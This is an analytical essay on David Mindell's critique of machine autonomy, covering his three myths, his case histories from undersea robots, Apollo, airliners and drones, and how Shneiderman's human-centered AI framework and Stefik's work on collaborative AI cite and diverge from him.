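# David Mindell's Critique of Machine Autonomy and Its Influence on Human-Centered AI

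## What Mindell argued about autonomy

David Mindell is a historian of engineering and a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He spent some 25 years engineering undersea robots, flies his own plane, and co-founded Humatics, a company that makes navigation systems for robots and trains. In *Our Robots, Ourselves: Robotics and the Myths of Autonomy* (Viking, October 2015), he argued that no working robot is fully autonomous, because people design it, supervise it, repair it and give it something to do. The computer scientists Ben Shneiderman and Mark Stefik have since cited the book for rather different aims, Shneiderman in arguing for tools that people control and Stefik in arguing for machines that collaborate.

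Automation here means a machine doing all or part of a task that a person would otherwise do. Autonomy means a machine's capacity to select its own actions toward a goal without moment-to-moment human direction. An autopilot that holds a set altitude is an example of automation, while a submersible that detects a trace of a hot spring and changes course to follow it without an operator's command has some autonomy.

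### The three myths

In his first chapter, Mindell rejects three beliefs. One, the myth of linear progress, is that technology moves from direct human involvement to remote presence (people working at a distance through a machine) and then to fully autonomous robots. In a talk at Google in October 2015, Mindell gave the example of the political scientist Peter Singer, who had written that policymakers and the technology itself were pushing people "out of the loop". Mindell saw no evidence that technology evolves this way on its own, and a good deal of evidence that people are becoming more closely involved with their machines.

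The myth of replacement is the idea that machines take over human jobs one for one. Mindell argues against it using research in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. Automation rarely just mechanizes a task, according to a passage from his book quoted in Hathaway's 2016 review, *Our Robots, Ourselves*. More often the task becomes more complex, and the workload grows or shifts to somebody else.

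Mindell also rejects the myth of full autonomy, the idea that robots can operate entirely on their own, today or in the future. He grants that machines act alone for stretches of time, but argues that a machine wholly independent of human direction would be useless because nobody would benefit from it. He told the Google audience that any apparently autonomous system has a "wrapper of human control" around it that makes it useful. He would therefore ask where the people are, which people they are, what they are doing and when, rather than whether a system is manned or unmanned.

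### The evidence: submarines, Apollo, airliners and drones

Most of the book consists of case histories, and Mindell worked in one of the fields it covers, undersea exploration. He joined the Deep Submergence Laboratory at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, as a junior engineer in the late 1980s, when he and his colleagues were convinced that exploration was moving from crewed submarines to remote robots and then to autonomous ones. The lab's remote robot, Jason, had hardly any autonomy. In *Robots and Humans Are Partners, Not Adversaries*, an excerpt from the book, Mindell (2015) recalls that even when Jason held a constant depth "automatically", the computer controlling it was on the ship. Jason instead changed how many people could take part in a dive. The crewed submarine Alvin carried a pilot and two others, while Jason's control van had room for its operators, a chief scientist and ten or twenty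 more people, who all argued about the pictures as they arrived by cable.

Autonomous vehicles followed, and the engineers expected them to operate independently. But Mindell explained to Guarino in *The Case for the Steering Wheel (and Against Truly Driverless Cars)*, a 2015 interview, that communication through water improved more than anyone had foreseen, and crews found it useful to stay in contact, even at a few bits per second. James Kinsey, a younger engineer at the lab, tried to build vehicles that would trace faint chemical signals to vents on the seafloor. He came to think that the task required an understanding of context that the vehicle might not have. A more mundane difficulty was that when an expensive vehicle suddenly headed southwest, the people on the ship could not tell whether the cause was a malfunction or an autonomous decision. By 2015 the Woods Hole family of vehicles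 included hybrids that switch between remote and autonomous operation. This is mainly evidence against the idea of linear progress, because autonomous operation, the supposed last stage, had begun to merge with remote operation, the stage before it.

Mindell got the idea for the book from Apollo. The engineers of the lunar spacecraft's computer at first imagined an interface with two buttons, one for going to the moon and one for coming home. They instead built a dense set of instruments and controls, partly because the astronauts pressed for it. Mindell's research also corrected the famous story of Neil Armstrong taking over from the computer to avoid a crater on the first landing. Armstrong never turned the computer off. He switched it from a highly automated targeting mode to one in which it held the craft's attitude while he steered with one hand and adjusted the rate of descent with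 the other.

In IEEE Spectrum's *Why fully autonomous robot cars hail from the 20th century*, another interview from the month of publication, Mindell said that Soviet spacecraft were more automated than American ones, mainly because their analog computers were less advanced. The American digital computer, which for a couple of years used 60% of the country's output of integrated circuits, let NASA involve the astronauts more. If that is right, "more advanced" and "more automated" are different things, which the myth of linear progress conflates. The two-button plan is also a small example of the myth of full autonomy failing once users were involved.

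Mindell reported that some airlines have backed away from automatic landing, which was expected to take the pilot's hands off the controls, in favor of head-up displays. These project guidance onto the pilot's view of the runway while the pilot flies. The space shuttle also had an automatic landing system, but its commanders never used it. They disliked it and could not test it, so they flew by hand, following cues that the same system generated. These are good examples of people staying in control but weaker evidence that people land better than machines, since the pilots stayed in control partly because they preferred to.

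The airliner case bears most directly on whether automation replaces people. Pilots now spend their time managing systems, making small corrections and catching errors, including those of air traffic controllers, according to MIT News' *Robots and us*, an article on the book's release. The job changed, and parts of it got harder. Mindell's example is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the automation abruptly handed control back to the crew, and the pilots, whose manual skills had faded, made contradictory inputs while the plane stalled. His remedy involves better automation. The software could have held the plane steady for some time without those sensors while the crew worked out what was wrong.

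Mindell's last example is the Predator, the US Air Force drone. He says its planners imagined an aircraft so autonomous that it would not need a ground station. He told Guarino that the resulting system took more than 150 people to operate, working in networks that spanned continents. In Robohub's *On the future of human-centered robotics* (2017), he put the number at "hundreds". Neither interview explains how he counted. The Predator is still his most vivid case against replacement, since taking one pilot out of the cockpit created work for many people, and it also counts against full autonomy.

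The Predator may not have needed all the people who worked around it. Mindell likes to quote *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), in which the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, wrote that fully autonomous systems do not exist, any more than fully autonomous soldiers do. The panel also found that the military was underusing autonomy that already worked, such as automated takeoff and landing, and wanted better software to cut manpower. So some of the people around the Predator were there because of rushed deployment and institutional habit. Others were doing something new, such as watching a single farmhouse for hours. The presence of either group is weak evidence about what machines can or cannot do alone.

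### The "perfect 5" and situated autonomy

Mindell borrows a scale to say how automated a system should be. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles, sets out ten levels of automation. At level 1 the person does the whole job. Over the next few levels the computer helps to find options and then recommends one. At level 5 it picks an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6 it tells the person in time to stop the action, and at level 7 it acts and reports afterwards. By level 10 the computer decides whether to do the job and whether to tell anyone.

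Mindell told MIT News that the digital computer let Apollo's engineers build "a less automated spacecraft that was closer to the perfect 5." He explained to Guarino that a "perfect 5" is a system whose user can move up and down the scale at will, to an 8 or 9 in some circumstances and a 2 or 3 in others. Armstrong's change of mode exemplifies this. Mindell did not mean level 5 itself or a machine that is half automated.

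Mindell's use of the scale is slightly odd, since such scales assign one number to each arrangement. The Defense Science Board had already called them counterproductive, because they direct attention to the computer instead of its collaboration with the operator, and because they suggest that a vehicle can stay at one level for a whole mission. The complaint about fixed levels does not apply to Mindell's version, but his version keeps the single line from human to machine, which Shneiderman would later replace with two separate axes.

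Mindell's more considered term is situated autonomy, which he described in the 2017 Robohub interview as autonomy that can be highly functional within human environments such as factories or cities. He said machines had made enormous progress in moving through physical space but were only beginning to learn to move through human space. He therefore saw the relationship between "people, robots, and infrastructure" as the thing to design. In 2019 he told MIT News that engineers, by contrast, picture autonomy as being "alone in the world", with no reliance on roads, signs or other people.

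Mindell argued that no interface, however good, could make up for a machine whose behavior people cannot anticipate. He worked with the company Aurora Flight Sciences on a full-size autonomous helicopter that would bring supplies to Marines in remote places. The Marines he consulted were terrified by the idea of an unmanned ten-ton aircraft bearing down on them, so the team gave a person on the ground, with no pilot's training and 15 minutes of instruction, a few commands: abort, circle, or choose another landing zone. The helicopter still scanned the terrain and proposed a landing site by itself. Each of its modes ran complicated algorithms, but the modes were few and predictable, and the engineers generated the user interface and the mission software from the same simple model.

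### A description, a forecast and a recommendation

Mindell moves freely between three claims that can stand or fall separately.

Mindell's descriptive claim, that people remain somewhere in the system, has a weak and a strong form. The weak form counts maintenance, programming and choosing a destination as human involvement. Asked about robot vacuum cleaners, for example, he told Guarino that they still need maintenance and still have to do a job that people want done. This form is almost impossible to refute, and it is compatible with a car that has nobody in the driver's seat. The case histories support the strong form, that people step in while the machine is working. The strong form is more useful because it could be false for a given machine.

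Mindell predicted that fully driverless cars would not be the most successful design. Google had moved from a car whose driver could take over to one with no steering wheel, and Hathaway reports that Mindell suspected the company of avoiding the hard problem of handing control back and forth. In the book Mindell calls the result "a more brittle, less functional solution than a rich, human-centered automation." He expected full autonomy in niches such as Disney World, college campuses and military bases, and thought the market would settle the question in about ten years. Robotaxis on ordinary city streets have since cast doubt on this forecast. He also predicted that Google would have to add human controls, if only because regulators would insist on a red stop button. A driverless taxi with a stop button and a support center would support that prediction but count against his forecast about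 fully driverless cars.

Mindell recommends designing the links between people and machines well, instead of treating them as leftovers to eliminate. His reasons are partly about values. Someone always decides how a car trades speed against safety, and he would rather it were the passenger than "somebody behind closed doors". One car built for the driverless races sponsored by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had a configuration file with 1,300 settings, and a person had to choose each one. His argument for openness about who decides would hold even if his forecast proved completely wrong.

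Mindell's cases come from the deep sea, space, war and aviation, so an obvious worry about his forecast is that they may not apply elsewhere. These extreme environments are informative because people there have had to rely on robots for decades and have the most experience with them. In *Missing Engagement*, a post on Overcoming Bias about 75 days after publication, the economist Robin Hanson noted that no one who expected rapid automation had offered a thoughtful reply to Mindell. Hanson guessed that some of them simply did not think the past was a guide. Mindell's standing answer is that he is not arguing from first principles and that there are "40 years' worth of examples".

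That answer establishes that the argument is empirical, but the sample differs in some ways from a city street. Kinsey's vehicles failed to cope because their tasks were poorly defined and their surroundings kept changing, whereas a taxi company drives the same mapped streets thousands of times a day and can learn from every trip. Mindell's remark about aircraft offers a better reply. He said engineers had solved unmanned flight through empty sky 20 years earlier but had barely begun on flight through crowded airspace and into busy airports. On that view, ordinary places are harder than extreme ones because other people are in them. This seems right about the difficulty, but a hard problem does not necessarily require a driver on board. Mindell himself was less dogmatic than the slogan suggests. When someone at Google asked whether the perfect 5 would still apply in 20 years, he said he thought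 so but could be proven wrong.

### Older criticism and later agreement

These ideas predate 2015. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper by a psychologist at University College London, describes what happens in factories and on flight decks when designers try to remove an unreliable human operator. The designers automate what they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator must also watch the machine, although people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when little happens on a display. In an emergency, the operator must take over using skills that have decayed from lack of practice. Bainbridge's central irony is that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the human contribution may be.

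The Air France 447 crash seems to illustrate Bainbridge's paper. But her argument also poses a problem for anyone who wants to keep a person in the loop, because a person whose only job is to monitor has, in her words, "an impossible task". Mindell responds to this problem by insisting that the driver stay deeply involved, which requires more of designers than a rule that someone must sit behind the wheel.

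The criticism was already decades old when Mindell made it, so a later author's resemblance to him is poor evidence of his influence. If the author merely names him in a list of works, that shows only that the author knew of the book. If the author bases a point on one of the myths he describes, or on one of his cases or terms, the influence is clear from the text. If the author agrees with him but never cites him, the idea could just as well have come from Bainbridge, the Defense Science Board or the author's own trouble with a machine.

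## Shneiderman's case for human control of highly automated systems

Ben Shneiderman, an emeritus professor of computer science at the University of Maryland, is a leading advocate of human-centered AI (HCAI), a design approach that aims to increase people's abilities and keep them in control of highly automated systems. He names Mindell among the critics of autonomy, but he had worked out his own main idea before naming him.

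### Where Shneiderman cites Mindell

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argued that designers can automate a system heavily and still give people a high level of control over it. Near the start, he lists critics who have written about the "ironies", "deadly myths", "conundrums" or "paradoxes" of autonomy. He cites Bainbridge for the ironies. For the deadly myths, he cites Mindell's book and a 2013 article by Jeffrey Bradshaw and three colleagues, who coined the phrase. He does not discuss Mindell's cases or three myths.

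That version of the paper is dated February 23, 2020. In the same sentence of his first draft, dated February 10, Shneiderman credits the deadly myths to Bradshaw and colleagues alone, and the references don't include Mindell. The draft does contain the complete two-dimensional framework, a chart that measures human control and computer automation on separate axes. The chart also appears in the slides of a talk at Stanford the previous October, *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2019). So Shneiderman added Mindell as another reference for a point he had already made.

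In the first draft of the same passage, Shneiderman wrote that people have to spend more effort monitoring autonomous computers, and in the second he added that this is because they are unsure what the computer will do. The addition resembles Mindell's story of the ship's crew who could not tell whether their vehicle had malfunctioned or made a decision. Shneiderman cites two other works for the point, so the timing is at most weak evidence of Mindell's influence. But in another 2020 article, *Design Lessons From AI's Two Grand Goals*, he cites Mindell, among others, for the point that operators are unsure what the computer will do and yet are responsible for the outcome. This use of Mindell is more specific than the list of myths, though still brief.

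Mindell's name doesn't appear in two of Shneiderman's later essays, but this is weak evidence against his influence. *Human-Centered AI*, in Issues in Science and Technology (2021), has no reference list, and *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems* (2022) has only four references, three of which Shneiderman wrote or co-wrote. The 2020 drafts are better evidence, but only about the origin of the chart. Shneiderman may have drawn more on Mindell afterwards, including in his book *Human-Centered AI* (2022).

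Shneiderman's general position is much older than Mindell's book. In 1997 he publicly debated Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab, who wanted software agents that would take the initiative on a user's behalf, while he wanted software that users could understand and control. *Human Responsibility for Autonomous Agents* (Shneiderman, 2007) used airbags and pacemakers as examples of machines that must react too fast for human control, and both examples reappear on the chart.

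Bradshaw and colleagues are a likelier source for the criticism of autonomy in the 2020 paper. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, they reject seven beliefs:

1. Autonomy has a single dimension.
2. "Levels of autonomy" are a sound scientific basis for planning the development of such systems.
3. Autonomy is a widget, a component that engineers can simply add to a machine.
4. Autonomous systems are in fact autonomous.
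5. Full autonomy, once achieved, makes collaboration between people and machines unnecessary.
6. Machines with more autonomy will act as simple substitutes for people, or as multipliers of what people can do.
7. Full autonomy is possible and always desirable.

The last four overlap heavily with what Mindell calls the myths of replacement and full autonomy. The first two matter more to Shneiderman, who designed his chart to get away from the single dimension that Mindell kept. Two of Bradshaw's co-authors, Robert Hoffman and David Woods, also commented on early drafts of Shneiderman's paper. So did Thomas Sheridan, who helped devise the ten levels, and Robin Murphy, a co-author of the Defense Science Board report. Shneiderman does not thank Mindell in the published version.

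Mindell told MIT News in 2015 that progress should be toward "trusted, transparent, reliable, safe autonomy." The slogan on Shneiderman's 2019 slides was "Trusted, Reliable & Safe", which repeats Mindell's adjectives in the same order without "transparent." Shneiderman may have borrowed the wording, but it is hard to tell, because these words are common in engineering and he had published an article on designing trust into online services in 2000. Mindell also varied his own wording, recommending "trusted, transparent, flexible collaboration" to IEEE Spectrum.

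The two men also use the words differently. Mindell uses them to describe how a machine should behave toward its user. He says a car should do what he wants, and only when he wants it. By the second draft, Shneiderman had changed his slogan to "Reliable, Safe & Trustworthy", because people sometimes trust systems that don't deserve it, and had tied each word to a kind of institution. In his account, reliability comes from engineering practices such as audit trails, safety from open management, and trustworthiness from independent oversight by bodies such as regulators and insurers. He also dropped Mindell's word "autonomy". According to the NZ Herald, he told the organizers of a conference on "Assured Autonomy" in February 2020 that even their title was wrong.

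### The two-dimensional framework

Sheridan and Verplank placed automation on a single scale of ten levels, on which more automation means less human control. Shneiderman admits that he had repeated this view in his own textbook. His chart instead plots automation on the horizontal axis and human control on the vertical axis, each from low to high, which produces four quadrants.

Simple devices such as clocks, mousetraps and land mines involve little human control or automation. Playing the piano, riding a bicycle and baking involve high human control and low automation. People do these activities partly for the satisfaction of getting better at them, so having a machine take over would defeat the purpose.

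High automation with low human control suits devices that must act before anyone could intervene, such as airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers and implantable defibrillators. Shneiderman therefore does not object in principle to machines that act by themselves, but he wants extremely careful design, extensive testing and continued monitoring once they are in use.

Shneiderman usually recommends the remaining quadrant, which combines high human control with high automation, especially for complex tasks that designers do not yet understand well. His everyday example is the digital camera. The user frames the picture and chooses the moment, while the camera sets the aperture and focus and compensates for shaking hands. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, the user can correct the focus by touching the right spot on the screen.

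A hospital device for pain relief shows how one product can fall into any of the four quadrants:

| Human control | Automation | Design for delivering pain medication |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | A drip gives a fixed amount at regular intervals |
| Low | High | A machine picks the dose from the time of day and body sensors |
| High | Low | The patient squeezes a trigger for more, within fixed limits |
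| High | High | The patient squeezes a trigger, and software works out a suitable dose |

More sensors may not solve the second design's problem, because they do not measure how much pain the patient feels. In the third design, a lockout between doses, typically 6 to 10 minutes, guards against an overdose. The fourth keeps the trigger, explains to patients why there are limits, and adds a control center where hospital staff monitor hundreds of pumps. This example is probably Shneiderman's best argument for the chart, since the patient and the software each contribute information that the other lacks.

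He also marks two dangers at the edges of the chart. His main example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose software was meant to prevent stalls. *AI Designed With Humans in Mind*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that in two crashes in 2018 and 2019, a faulty sensor caused the software to keep pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to pull up. The crashes killed 346 people. Shneiderman says the designers believed the system could not fail, so they left it out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it.

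"Excessive automation" is a slightly misleading name for the problem with the 737 MAX, because hiding the automation from the pilots who shared its task seems a worse mistake than the amount of it. The pilots and the software were both trying to set the aircraft's pitch, and the pilots may not have known that the software existed. Drivers can't override an airbag either, but they aren't trying to do its job at the same moment.

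The opposite danger is excessive human control, where a design lets people make deadly mistakes that a machine could have prevented. Shneiderman's remedies are mostly interlocks. For example, a pilot can engage the reverse thrusters only when a landing-gear gauge shows that the plane is on the ground, and some train systems stop the engineer from taking a curve too fast. None of Mindell's three myths covers this danger, because all three involve expecting too much from machines.

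### Apollo on the chart

Apollo's landing computer, Mindell's favorite example, shows what the second axis adds. Mindell puts it near the middle of the ten-level scale. Shneiderman does not plot it, but it would plausibly fall under high automation and high human control, because the computer was still holding the craft's attitude while Neil Armstrong steered.

Armstrong's change of mode is mostly a move upward on the chart, because he gained control over where to land while the computer handed over only part of its work. On a single line, the same change looks like a retreat from automation. The chart also separates Apollo from a cruder machine that would be rated 5 because it did half the job and left the rest to the crew. That machine would be in the middle of the chart, well short of Apollo's corner.

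The second axis also clears up an oddity in Mindell's account. He called the spacecraft "less automated", but he also told MIT News that its computer gave the astronauts "true control over the landing". With two axes, one can say the astronauts had control without calling the spacecraft less automated. Shneiderman wrote in 2022 that people who use successful systems can choose how much automated help they want, which is very close to what Mindell meant by a "perfect 5".

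But Apollo also shows a weakness in the chart, whose notion of "human control" is rather loose. Shneiderman gives the elevator as an example of high control combined with high automation. The rider presses a button, a light confirms the request, a display shows the current floor, and firefighters can override the system. By that standard, the Apollo engineers' abandoned two-button plan might also have qualified, as might a driverless taxi whose passenger enters an address. If choosing a destination is enough, nearly as many systems have high human control as have the maintenance and programming that Mindell counts as human involvement.

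Shneiderman could reply that an elevator runs in a standardized shaft, and that less predictable tasks require finer control. He does say that computers can take over more of a task as its setting becomes standardized. That is reasonable, but it means that the right amount of control depends on the task, and neither axis of the chart has units. Shneiderman calls for objective measures of control and autonomy. Until these exist, any position on the chart, including the one given to Apollo here, is a judgment that another designer could dispute.

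### When control and automation compete

Shneiderman told The Next Web (2022) that levels of automation keep alive "the misguided idea that it is a zero-sum game". But the idea seems correct for a single decision at a single moment. If a patient squeezes the trigger during the lockout, the pump either delivers the drug or doesn't, so any authority the designer gives the pump is taken from the patient.

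His 2022 essay can be used to answer this objection, though he does not present it as a reply. One of the four types of control it describes, *degree of control*, replaces the levels and lets a designer treat each part of a job differently. Parking can be highly automated, for example, but he thinks a driver should take full control around emergency vehicles because police may be giving hand signals. In *shared control*, people handle some features and the computer handles others, as with the camera. *Evolution of control* is the gradual change in who does what as a device improves, which took several decades for automatic transmissions.

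The fourth type, *time frames of control*, does the most to answer the objection. Shneiderman distinguishes at least four time frames in the operation of an aircraft:

- Automatic systems control the engines every millisecond.
- Pilots control the plane from minute to minute.
- Ground controllers and airline managers make decisions about speed, altitude and flight plans from hour to hour.
- Airline managers decide on maintenance from week to week, using recorded data from each plane and from all aircraft of the same design.

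The engine controller and the maintenance manager are never responsible for the same decision. Automation in one time frame can even increase human control in the next, since a pilot who had to adjust the engines continuously would have little attention left for the route. Similarly, NASA's Mars rovers steer around obstacles by themselves, while people on Earth choose the destinations and deal with equipment failures.

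Dividing the decisions between a person and a machine answers the objection for most of what a complex system does, but it does not show that both can have full control of the same decision. The 737 MAX software caused a problem of this kind because it acted on the plane's pitch at the same time as the pilots.

Shneiderman asks whether a car's top speed should be capped at 20 miles per hour over the legal limit. Such a cap would prevent many deaths, but it could also delay a parent who is taking an injured child to the hospital. He wants people to be able to override machines, but he also wants machines to prevent reckless driving. Giving people and machines control at different times would not resolve this conflict, so a designer has to favor one aim over the other. Shneiderman leaves the question to the reader.

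Time frames also make it easy to overstate human control. Someone controls almost any machine over a long enough period, but a manager who reviews maintenance every week cannot help with the next ten seconds of a flight. Mindell's habit of asking which people are involved, and when, is a good check on this. Designers who claim high human control should be able to name a person who can act in the time frame where the harm would happen.

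Even with an override, a person must be ready to intervene. Someone who rarely uses the override is like Bainbridge's operator, who watches a machine that seldom needs help. Shneiderman concedes that fading skills and lapses in vigilance remain difficult problems. His later essay suggests using AI to alert people and give them immediate feedback on their performance. This might help, but he offers no evidence that it is enough.

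Shneiderman expected the driver's role to shrink as cars' safety features improved, with more supervisory control from regional centers. In supervisory control, people set goals and intervene while a machine performs the detailed actions. He compared these centers to air traffic control and imagined each one managing the flow of thousands of cars. The human control he defends can therefore come from outside the vehicle, whereas Mindell in 2015 wanted to keep the driver deeply involved.

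### What reviewers took from the book

Reviews of Shneiderman's 2022 book give some idea of which arguments spread further. *Human-Centered AI, by Ben Shneiderman*, a 2024 review in Business Ethics Quarterly, repeats the case for two axes and attributes his change of mind to the harm automation had done, such as a fatal Tesla crash. The *Book Review* published by HFES, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, highlights his demand that automation be comprehensible, predictable and controllable. The reviewer names Sheridan as a predecessor for Shneiderman's remotely operated "tele-bots". Two reviews are a small sample, but both present Shneiderman's own framework, and Sheridan's work is part of the older research on which Mindell also drew.

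Shneiderman prefers these tele-bots to AI teammates, and in his 2020 paper he denies that computers are teammates or collaborators. Mindell did not object to the word "collaboration", and had told IEEE Spectrum that researchers should be working on collaboration between people and autonomous systems.

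## Mindell's argument in research and policy on human-machine teams

Human-machine teaming means designing systems in which people and machines depend on each other to reach a shared goal. The machine is often described as a teammate. Mark Stefik, a longtime researcher at the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), wants machines that would deserve to be called teammates. In arguing for them, he cites the same book that Shneiderman cites.

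### What Stefik takes from the book

In the 1980s Stefik helped build Colab, an electronic meeting room at PARC with a wall-sized display and software that let several people organize ideas together. Colab was a tool for human collaboration, but in *Roots and Requirements for Collaborative AIs*, Stefik (2024) calls for AIs that collaborate, learn, and share what they learn. He complains that research projects typically produce AIs that learn but don't collaborate, or systems that support teams but don't learn. He thinks AIs could develop these abilities roughly as children do, by building up from perception and movement to language and working with others.

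The paper mentions Mindell twice. Stefik lists his book, alongside Shneiderman's, among recent books that separate hype from reality. He describes it as drawing on extreme environments where neither fully remote operation nor full autonomy is workable. This slightly overstates what Mindell's cases show, since the undersea robot Jason was almost entirely remote and worked well enough to change who could take part in a dive.

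Stefik also quotes a passage in which Mindell applies the lessons of extreme environments to driverless cars. Mindell expects problems from system failures, uneven skill among users, lapses of attention, fading manual skills and growing reliance on the automation. He calls the transfer of control between the automation and the driver the most challenging problem. Stefik pairs this passage with the "autonomy paradox", a 2011 term for the way autonomous systems that are supposed to save labor often increase the training burden on their users. Operators wonder what the machine is doing, why, and what it will do next.

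Mindell clearly influenced Stefik, who bases a point on his analysis rather than just listing him. But Stefik adopts only Mindell's diagnosis. Nothing in the passage implies that a car should learn to collaborate with its driver, and Mindell's remedies were better interfaces and more predictable machines. Stefik's goal owes more to AI researchers such as Barbara Grosz, who argued in the 1990s that designers must build collaboration into a system from the start. Stefik could probably have written much the same paper without Mindell.

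### What a machine teammate would need

Stefik takes his requirements from *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"*, a 2004 article by the psychologist Gary Klein and four colleagues. Three of those colleagues, David Woods, Jeffrey Bradshaw and Robert Hoffman, later co-wrote the "seven deadly myths" article that Shneiderman cites. So some of the same people supplied both Shneiderman's criticism of autonomy and Stefik's specification for a teammate. But Klein's group was explaining how hard it would be to build human-like collaborators and, as Stefik acknowledges, did not recommend building them.

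Three of the ten challenges bear most directly on Mindell's cases:

- **Common ground** is the shared knowledge and assumptions that let people coordinate. Klein's group says teammates must keep renewing an agreement to repair it when something goes wrong. Stefik illustrates this with a technician who spends several phone calls trying to work out why a wood stove is dripping creosote. When he finally visits, he finds a five-ounce fishing weight on the damper, which the customer's wife had suggested to stop it clinking. The customer hadn't mentioned it because the technician never asked.
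- **Predictability** has to run both ways. A machine should anticipate what its teammates will do, and it should act "neither capriciously nor unobservably" itself. Mindell's submersible that suddenly headed southwest failed this test even if it had an excellent reason, because the people on the ship couldn't see the reason.
- **Being directable** means that people can change what the machine is doing as circumstances change. A method called Coactive Design, which Matthew Johnson and colleagues published in 2014, has designers examine directability, together with observability and predictability, wherever one party's work depends on the other's.

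The Marines' supply helicopter does well on two of these, since a person on the ground could redirect it and predict what it would do. It had much less common ground with that person; if a Marine misunderstood why it was circling, the helicopter presumably could not detect the misunderstanding.

Learning makes this harder because people have to update their expectations each time a machine changes its behavior, which fits poorly with Mindell's preference for a few stable modes. Stefik could answer that human teammates learn all the time and cope by telling each other what has changed, and that this is why he wants learning and collaboration together. That seems right as a goal, but a machine that learns without being able to explain itself could be a worse partner than a simpler one.

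### Tool or teammate?

Mindell himself spoke favorably of human-machine teamwork on a panel at a June 2017 forum of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) in Denver. *Researchers Discuss Need for Teamwork Between Humans and Machines* (Godofsky, 2017) reports that he said the best chess players were people working with computers, who could beat either people or computers alone. He also described archaeologists who were skeptical of robotics until autonomous data collection gave them an overview they could not have gotten otherwise.

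Chess was a risky example, because a person may stop contributing anything as the program improves. The archaeologists are a better example, but they fit Shneiderman's view just as easily, since a machine that surveys a site for people to interpret could be a very good instrument.

The ethicist Wendell Wallach read the book similarly when it came out. In a Washington Post article quoted by MIT News, he credited Mindell with showing that people and robots can do complementary work, become "inextricably entangled" and change together over time. This goes further than saying that people supervise machines, because people and robots also change each other. But Wallach doesn't call the robots teammates, and people can be entangled with their tools too.

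Shneiderman objects to the word "teammate" because computers bear no responsibility for what they do and have different abilities from people, which makes human teamwork a poor model for designing them. He also doubts that designers can deliver the "perfect teammate" the word implies, and expects users to feel misled. He prefers the terms "supertools", "tele-bots" and "active appliances".

*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies study of research needs for the US Air Force, concedes much of this. It says people should be in charge of the team, partly because they are legally and morally responsible, and cites Shneiderman among others. It also says that giving an AI system human-like features is misleading, and that the AI systems of the time fell well short of being effective teammates.

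The committee disagrees with Shneiderman about what a team is. It defines a team as members with different roles who depend on one another to reach a common goal. A soldier's rifle, helmet and map don't qualify as members because they have no interdependent capabilities or shared understanding. A search dog can qualify, and the committee gives the example of the response to the 2021 condominium collapse in Surfside, Florida, where people, dogs and drones had interdependent roles. A dog can be a teammate even though nobody holds it legally responsible, so Shneiderman's point about responsibility shows only that a machine isn't the equal of a human teammate, and the committee never claimed it was.

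The committee also argues, more practically, that the need for coordination grows as machines become more capable, whatever they are called. It describes an experiment in which a "synthetic teammate" helped two people operate a remotely piloted aircraft. The software could communicate in restricted English, but according to the National Academies, it did not anticipate what its human teammates needed to know. They had to ask, which delayed the processing of targets. They also began to copy its behavior, and coordination broke down across the team. Today's language models converse far better than that software did, but fluency alone would not fix its main failing, which was not providing information at the right time.

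This is good evidence that coordination matters and weaker evidence that machines should be called "teammates". Shneiderman could accept the requirement and call the result a supertool that supplies information before people ask for it. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, describes a 2019 study in which researchers told some participants that their partner was human-like and others that it was machine-like. The label changed how people behaved but did not significantly improve performance. One study is limited evidence, but it suggests that Shneiderman is right to care about the label and that designers shouldn't rely on it to improve performance.

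The history doesn't settle the dispute either. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on human-AI collaboration, traces the dispute to two computing pioneers of the 1960s. It links the idea of AI as a teammate to J.C.R. Licklider, who wrote of "symbiosis" between people and computers, and the idea of AI as a tool to Douglas Engelbart, who wanted to augment human intellect. Stefik instead treats both men as founders of intelligence augmentation, in which the computer is a tool, and points out that the government office Licklider founded paid for Engelbart's research. The argument continues in *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?*, a set of essays that the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* put online in June 2025 and assigned to its June 2026 issue.

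Both sides can draw on Mindell's book. Shneiderman can cite Mindell's insistence that a car do only what its driver wants, which would keep it from being a good teammate, since a good teammate sometimes acts unasked or objects. In an excerpt quoted by MIT News, Mindell also wrote that the Mars rovers are "more like programmable, mobile laboratories than scientists," which is almost exactly what Shneiderman means by a tele-bot.

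The teaming researchers can point to the handover problem, which is a failure of coordination between two parties who share a job. They can also cite Mindell's view that the most advanced technologies are those "most deeply embedded in, and responsive to, human and social networks." A machine can hardly respond to people without some model of their intentions, and modeling those intentions is another of Klein's ten challenges.

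Mindell's rejection of the three myths does not settle the matter. It implies that people remain involved with the machine, but people are involved with both hammers and sled dogs. The choice between the two views depends on how much initiative a machine should take, and Mindell's answer to that varied with the job.

### Defense policy

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, made a version of Mindell's argument three years before his book appeared. It wrote in its 2012 report that human operators supervise all autonomous systems at some level. Any influence therefore ran from the board to Mindell.

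The National Academies study covers the same problems for a military sponsor, but its reference list doesn't include Mindell. It does include Bainbridge, the "seven deadly myths" article, and Sheridan and Verplank's levels of automation. In the introduction, the committee warns that people overseeing automation misunderstand it, stop paying attention, repeat its errors and lose their manual skills. This list is close to the one Stefik quotes from Mindell, and the committee supports it with decades of human-factors research. The Surfside example came from Robin Murphy, a co-author of the 2012 report, who spoke at the committee's workshop and gave it a direct link to the older work that didn't depend on Mindell.

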